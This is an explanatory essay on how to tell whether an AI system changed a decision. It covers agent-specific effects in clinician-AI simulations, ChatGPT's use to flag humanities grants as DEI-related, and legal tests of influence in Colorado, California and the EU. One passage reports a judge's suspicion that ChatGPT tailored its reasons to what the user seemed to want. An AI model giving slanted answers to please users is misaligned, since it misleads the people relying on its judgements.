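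Suggesting Q instead of P raises survival by 25 points. Twenty of those points, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call the agent-specific effect, pass through the clinician. The other five arise because Q is ten points better than P for the half of patients who receive it.

Treatment usually takes several rounds, which makes the third scenario harder to construct. The clinician's later decisions depend on the patient's condition and the AI's later suggestions, and her earlier decisions affect both. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore first let the clinician and the AI respond freely to Q and record the clinician's decisions. They then return to the scenario with P, keep the AI's later actions from that scenario, and replace only the clinician's decisions with the recorded ones.

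This method detects effects that a simpler one misses. A clinician might ignore the AI's suggestions but take over whenever a patient becomes critical. If the investigator changed only the suggestion the clinician saw, the clinician's behavior would stay the same, and the effect passing through her would appear to be zero. But treatment Q could affect whether she took over by changing the patient's condition.

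In simulations, much of an action's effect often passed through other agents. Researchers generally can't measure the size of this effect from real data without further assumptions, because it depends on a third scenario that combines events from two others and never happens. The method also doesn't determine who deserves blame or praise. For example, an AI's poor suggestion can save a patient by alarming the clinician, but the AI doesn't deserve praise for making it.

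### ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and education. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young officials at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), ran the process. President Trump had created DOGE to cut spending. On 7 May 2026, the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

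Her opinion and the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a filing by one of the groups that sued, describe several ways in which people marked grants for possible cancellation:

1. NEH staff rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding.
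2. Fox searched grant descriptions for words such as "BIPOC", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". According to the plaintiffs, he claimed that he later discarded this list.
3. For grants that staff had marked "N/A", Fox used ChatGPT. He submitted 1,162 short descriptions and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a "Yes" or "No" and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters.
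4. The officials treated any other grant from the Biden years as wasteful unless it fitted the new administration's priorities.

Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT or know how it interpreted the term. The words "at all" also set a very low bar. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT gave reasons to suit what the user seemed to want. An investigator with access to the same version could test this by submitting the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question.

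Fox combined the staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers in a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants, so 1,057 is not the number of grants that ChatGPT flagged. He and Cavanaugh then turned to roughly 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. In the end, the cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

### Mass cuts, individual grants and written reasons

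Whether ChatGPT made a difference depends on which outcome the claim concerns.

ChatGPT almost certainly did not cause the mass cuts. On 12 March, the day the officials first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent those leaders a spreadsheet of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million left to pay, and noted that the government could presumably claw the money back. Fox had not yet received the staff ratings that he used to decide which grants to run through ChatGPT. Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". The officials also did not need ChatGPT to work quickly, because one person could have read all 1,162 descriptions in under 20 hours at a minute each.

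ChatGPT may have changed the officials' decisions on some grants, but probably not many. About 420 of the 1,477 grants on the lists had no DEI label. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so the 40 or so grants that were kept presumably had no label either. That means a grant without the label still had about a 91% chance of being cancelled (420 / 460).

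The plaintiffs' figures allow a rough estimate of how many flagged grants would have survived without ChatGPT. If the 400 unflagged grants were all among the 1,162 that Fox submitted, ChatGPT flagged about 760. If those grants would otherwise have fared like the unlabelled ones, about 9% of them, or nearly 70, would have survived.

That figure could be too high. The survivors were largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, and Fox might have labelled many of the other grants himself. It could be too low, because McDonald thought the projects his staff had marked "N/A" were harmless, and he might have saved more of them if they had carried no label. However, he asked the officials to spare projects whose stated reasons showed no DEI component, and they refused.

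Two grants show how the answer can vary. One supported a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. Fox testified that it was "inherently related to DEI", so he would probably have flagged it without ChatGPT. The other would have paid to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT flagged it on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion. An official reading the description himself would be much less likely to think of that, but he might still have cancelled the grant because it dated from the Biden years.

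If so, the Boston grant is a case of pre-emption. ChatGPT's "Yes" put it on the list first, but the presumption against Biden-era grants would have led to its cancellation anyway. The "Yes" then fails the but-for test, but it is a cause of the cancellation on Wright's test and on Halpern's definition. Similarly, McMahon could find that the officials cancelled the 1,057 grants solely because of their supposed connection to DEI, even though most would probably have been cancelled anyway, because she was describing the reason they acted on, not what they would have done without it.

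ChatGPT most clearly influenced the written reasons. Fox copied its explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale", which would otherwise have been blank or contained something else. But the letters to grantees didn't include these explanations. They all used much the same wording, which cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. So ChatGPT probably didn't change the reasons grantees were given.

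### The government's "chosen instrument"

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE's officials had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The government could not identify a case in which Fox had disagreed with one of ChatGPT's reasons and spared the grant.

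As with the bail judges, agreement alone doesn't prove influence. But McMahon did not need to know what the officials would have done without ChatGPT, because she was deciding who was responsible for the classifications. A person who uses a tool to do something is responsible for doing it, even if they could have done it without the tool.

Her ruling did not depend on ChatGPT alone either. She found that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. That lack of authority would have made the cancellations unlawful however the officials had chosen the grants.

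The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations. It also says that McDonald cancelled the grants, relying on information from subordinates, but McMahon found otherwise. DOGE staff had put McDonald's name on the letters, and he had told Fox in an email, "it's your decision". Two days before the mass cancellation, Fox had written to him that DOGE would carry out the plans that week and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". McMahon took this to mean that the cancellations would go ahead with or without him. If McDonald had refused, the letters might have lacked his name, but the grantees would almost certainly have lost their money that week anyway.

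## What do laws count as influence by an automated system?

Judge McMahon could rule on the humanities grants without deciding what the officials would have done if they hadn't used ChatGPT. Most laws on automated decisions don't require an answer to that question either. Some laws apply if a system could have altered a decision. Others apply if the person deciding gave the system's output enough weight, and others apply unless someone shows that the system made no difference. The same tool can therefore count as an influence in one jurisdiction but not in another.

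### One job and 200 applicants

An employer receives 200 applications for one job. A tool ranks them, and the recruiter reads only the top 20. Without the tool, she would have read the first 20 to arrive. Three of the people she turns down are:

- Rosa, who applied early. The tool ranks her 150th, so nobody reads her application. Without the tool, the recruiter would have read it and hired her.
- Sam, who applied late and whom the tool ranks 160th. The recruiter would not have reached his application either way.
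- Tess, whom the tool ranks eighth. The recruiter reads her application and rejects her because she lacks a licence that the job requires.

Compared with reading applications in order of arrival, using the tool changed the outcome for Rosa, who would otherwise have got the job, but merely coincided with the other two rejections. At most one of the 199 unsuccessful applicants can have lost the job because of the tool, since only one person would have got it otherwise. The tool affects more people by changing whose applications get read. If its ranking is unrelated to the order of arrival, about two people (20 × 20 / 200) will be in both the tool's top 20 and the first 20 to arrive. About 18 applications therefore go unread because of the tool, and about 18 others get read because of it.

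### From capacity to effect in Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that made an important decision about a person or were a "substantial factor" in making it. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome".

The ranking was capable of changing the outcome for Rosa and Sam, since a higher rank would have got their applications read. Tess's case is less clear because rankings can change hiring decisions in general, but no rank would have given her a licence. An employer can check for this capacity before hiring anyone by changing the ranks on sample applications and seeing whether recruiters decide differently. But almost any output a recruiter reads could change some decision, so a test based on capacity excludes very little.

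No court had to resolve these questions, because the law never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced it in May 2026 and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending and insurance. An output "materially influences" a decision under the new law if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision, meaning that its role is more than trivial.
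2. It "affects the outcome". The listed ways of doing this include ranking, scoring, recommending and "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made".

The second condition has two readings. If "affects the outcome" means that the result would have been different without the tool, the tool influenced only Rosa's rejection. But the list includes changes in how someone decides, and the ranking changed how the decision was made for every applicant. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) takes the broader view and adds that an output will usually be more than a minimal factor, because otherwise an employer would have no reason to use the tool. That is a weak argument about effects, since institutions have adopted tools that turned out to change few decisions, as some courts did with risk scores.

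The law excludes tools that people use solely to organise or summarise information for human review. An alphabetical list of applicants would probably be exempt, while a ranking by predicted performance is not, although either could determine which applications a busy recruiter never reaches. The law also excludes advertising, search and content moderation.

### The attorney general's presumption

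Colorado's legislature allowed the attorney general to adopt presumptions about material influence. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for comment. Under the standard that was stricter for employers, a factor was de minimis only if its impact on the outcome was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the other, an output could be de minimis if independent information played a significantly larger role.

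Both standards presumed influence when the output concerned the person, the decision-maker saw the output or used it to screen what she saw, and her decision matched it. They differed in how an employer could rebut the presumption. Under the stricter standard, the employer could offer evidence that the decision-maker had recorded her own judgement before seeing the output. Under the other, rebuttal depended on whether she had reviewed substantial other information and had the authority and expertise to decide for herself.

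An earlier record is much better evidence of what she would have done without the tool, for the same reason that draft decisions were useful in the housing office. A careful review shows only that she could have reached the decision alone.

The department adopted its rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes an example from them in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The rules presume that the score influenced the decision because the manager saw it, but the employer can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list has no such evidence.

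According to Staney, the evidence can include that the manager independently reviewed substantial information and had enough time, authority and expertise. This is close to the more lenient August standard. An employer can also point to a decision that conflicted with the tool's output. That is reasonable evidence that the manager didn't defer to the tool, but the tool may still have influenced the decision, because people sometimes react against a recommendation.

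The recruiter who reads only 20 applications is in a weaker position than that hiring manager. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that the adopted rules also cover outputs that filter or narrow the information a decision-maker considers. The employer could defend its treatment of Tess by showing that the recruiter read her application and found no licence, but it has no such review for Rosa or Sam. The presumption would therefore probably stand for Sam, although the tool did not change his outcome.

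Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at the October hearing on the rules disagreed about whether a tool materially influences a decision when its output and an independent human review produce the same result. Some wanted a standard based on reliance, while others supported the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the department should narrow the presumption to match the statute.

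A lawsuit could still stop the law. xAI, a large AI developer, challenged the 2024 version in April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened in support, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the new law. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the new law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The rules become final only after the attorney general issues a formal opinion and they are published.

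### When a score carries most of the weight

European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. This creates a problem when one company produces a score and another acts on it. For example, a lender can say that its staff made the decision, while the credit agency that scored the applicant can say that it only supplied a number.

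In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The case arose after a woman who had been refused credit asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained the method in outline but kept the weights secret. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The ruling did not ban credit scores, because the law allows such decisions in some circumstances, for example with explicit consent.

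This is a test of weight, and weight is different from effect. Suppose an employer gives an interview 90% of the weight and an AI score 10%:

total = 0.9 × interview + 0.1 × AI score

If an interview counts for 90% of a candidate's total and an AI score for 10%, a candidate who gets 80 for the interview and 90 from the AI has a total of 81. Another who gets 82 and 60 has a total of 79.8. The AI score decides who gets the job, because the second candidate would have won on the interview alone. If the same candidate had led on both measures, the AI score would have changed nothing, even with 90% of the weight. Similarly, a lender that refuses almost everyone with a poor SCHUFA score might have refused most of them on other grounds. The court didn't need to know whether it would have, because the question was who had in practice made the decision.

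California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for a privacy professionals' association, calls the thresholds in California and Colorado "vastly different". Under California's rules, the recruiter would probably count as involved in Tess's rejection, but nobody was involved in Rosa's or Sam's.

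### Two tests in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act includes a counterfactual test. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The distortion must substantially impair their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

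The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies if a technique has either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so the provider need not intend the distortion. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A chatbot that changes a person's mind with accurate, openly presented arguments has influenced that person, but the ban does not apply.

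An experiment could supply much of the evidence. Suppose a company tests a shopping assistant with and without a deceptive countdown clock, and 12% of users take out an expensive loan with the clock compared with 7% without it. At least five in every hundred users who saw the clock took a loan they would not otherwise have taken. Since the ban mentions groups as well as individuals, a regulator might not need to identify those users, but would still have to show significant harm. The neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability, also requires distorted behaviour and harm but omits the words about a decision that people would not otherwise have taken.

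Article 6(3) serves a different purpose. The Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems in listed areas, including recruitment, but exempts those that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's preamble explains that an exempt system has no impact on the substance of a decision and therefore on its outcome. The exemption covers four kinds of system:

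- those that perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
- those that improve the result of work a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a document;
- those that detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- those that do preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

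The assessment here is based on what the provider designed the system to do, so it can happen before there are any decisions to study. This makes the test practical, but people may use the system differently from how the provider describes. For example, a summary intended as preparation could determine the outcome of a case if the official reads nothing else.

The ranking tool would not qualify for the exemption, even if the employer could prove that its rankings had never changed a decision. The Act treats a listed system as high-risk whenever it profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate how well they are likely to perform at work.

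### Presumed causation in product liability

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Article 10 provides two ways to presume the causal link:

- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect.
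- The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the link is likely.

Suppose a defective app recommends insulin doses that are too high, and a user collapses from low blood sugar. Such a defect typically results in this kind of harm, so the court presumes that the app caused the collapse. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, perhaps with logs showing that the user hadn't opened the app for a week. Without the presumption, the user might have had to prove that she followed the app's advice and would have taken a safer dose without it.

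How much the second presumption helps will depend on how national courts interpret "likely". If they take it to mean "more likely than not", the presumption would add little in countries where civil claimants already have to meet only that standard.

Rosa could not use either presumption to claim her lost salary. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination.

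The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output, though claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm.

### Rulings on chatbots and feeds

Courts can find, without statistical evidence, that a chatbot changed a person's decision. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot led him to believe he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He said he would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full price. The tribunal found this consistent with his behaviour, since he had looked into bereavement fares beforehand and pursued the refund afterwards. What he would have done otherwise was simple to state and his conduct supported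 it, which is rarely true of claims about mental health or radicalisation.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue most of her claims that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. The ruling was not a finding of causation, because courts at that stage assume that the alleged facts are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider whether the allegations were true.

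Claims about the influence of social media feeds have had different results under different legal tests. In 2022, a coroner in London concluded that online content had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, and noted that algorithms had supplied some of it without her requesting it. The coroner did not have to find that she would otherwise have lived, and an inquest does not decide liability. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The court relied mainly on a federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, but also held that the complaint did not plausibly allege proximate cause, meaning a close enough connection between the conduct and the harm.

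In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is "more than a remote or trivial factor". Judges can add a but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. They omit this test when two independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm, which is the main situation where it fails. The verdict does not bind other juries or establish that social media harms young people in general.

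### The verdicts on the recruiter's tool

The table applies these tests to the three applicants, as if the same events had taken place in each jurisdiction.

| Test | Rosa | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for, compared with reading in order of arrival | Yes | No | No |
| Colorado 2024: capable of altering the outcome | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Colorado 2026: narrow reading of "affects the outcome" | Yes | No | No |
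| Colorado 2026: presumption in the adopted rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, but probably rebuttable |
| California: no human involvement | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| EU data protection law: solely automated decision | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 5: manipulation | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 6(3): high-risk despite the exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product Liability Directive: presumed causation of covered damage | No | No | No |

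The tests disagree most clearly in Sam's case. The tool made no difference to him compared with reading applications in order of arrival, but no person considered his application, and several laws address that situation. If the comparison were a recruiter who read all 200 applications, the tool might be the reason he didn't get the job. The result of the but-for test depends on which alternative a court accepts, and an employer will prefer the one that makes its tool look harmless.

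### The case for and against proving a counterfactual

Some legal duties apply before anyone can know whether a tool will change the result. Colorado, for example, requires employers to notify applicants before using a covered tool. After the decision, Rosa can't find out that she was the exception among 199 rejected applicants, and the recruiter, who never read her application, doesn't know either. If Rosa had to prove that the tool changed her result before she could ask for an explanation, she would be unable to, because she would need the explanation as evidence.

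The remedies are also modest. A rejected applicant in Colorado gets an account of the tool's role within 30 days, can correct inaccurate data, and can ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. A review would give Rosa something close to the missing comparison, because someone would finally read her application, but the job may be gone by then. She cannot sue under the new law because only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must usually allow 60 days to correct a fixable violation.

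The main argument against these broad tests is that they cover many people whom the tool did not affect. An employer with one vacancy could have to send 199 notices about a tool that changed the result for at most one recipient. Applicants who get a notice after every rejection may stop reading them. Crenshaw also complains that the department has not estimated what compliance will cost businesses, which makes it hard to judge whether they can be ready in time.

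Rebuttable presumptions can also reward the wrong behaviour. An employer might document long reviews that change nothing, or have managers occasionally override good recommendations to create evidence of independence. It might also abandon a tool that picks candidates better than its recruiters, since reading applications in order of arrival triggers none of these duties.

These objections are much stronger when the remedy is compensation. Telling Sam that a tool ranked him 160th and nobody read his application is accurate and might be useful to him. Paying him for a job he would not have got is harder to justify. Colorado's law partly reflects this difference. Its presumption helps determine whether the duties to notify, explain and review apply, while a discrimination claim still requires proof of discrimination under existing law. In such claims, courts decide how much of the fault lies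 with the developer and how much with the employer, and the developer is liable only if its tool materially influenced the decision.
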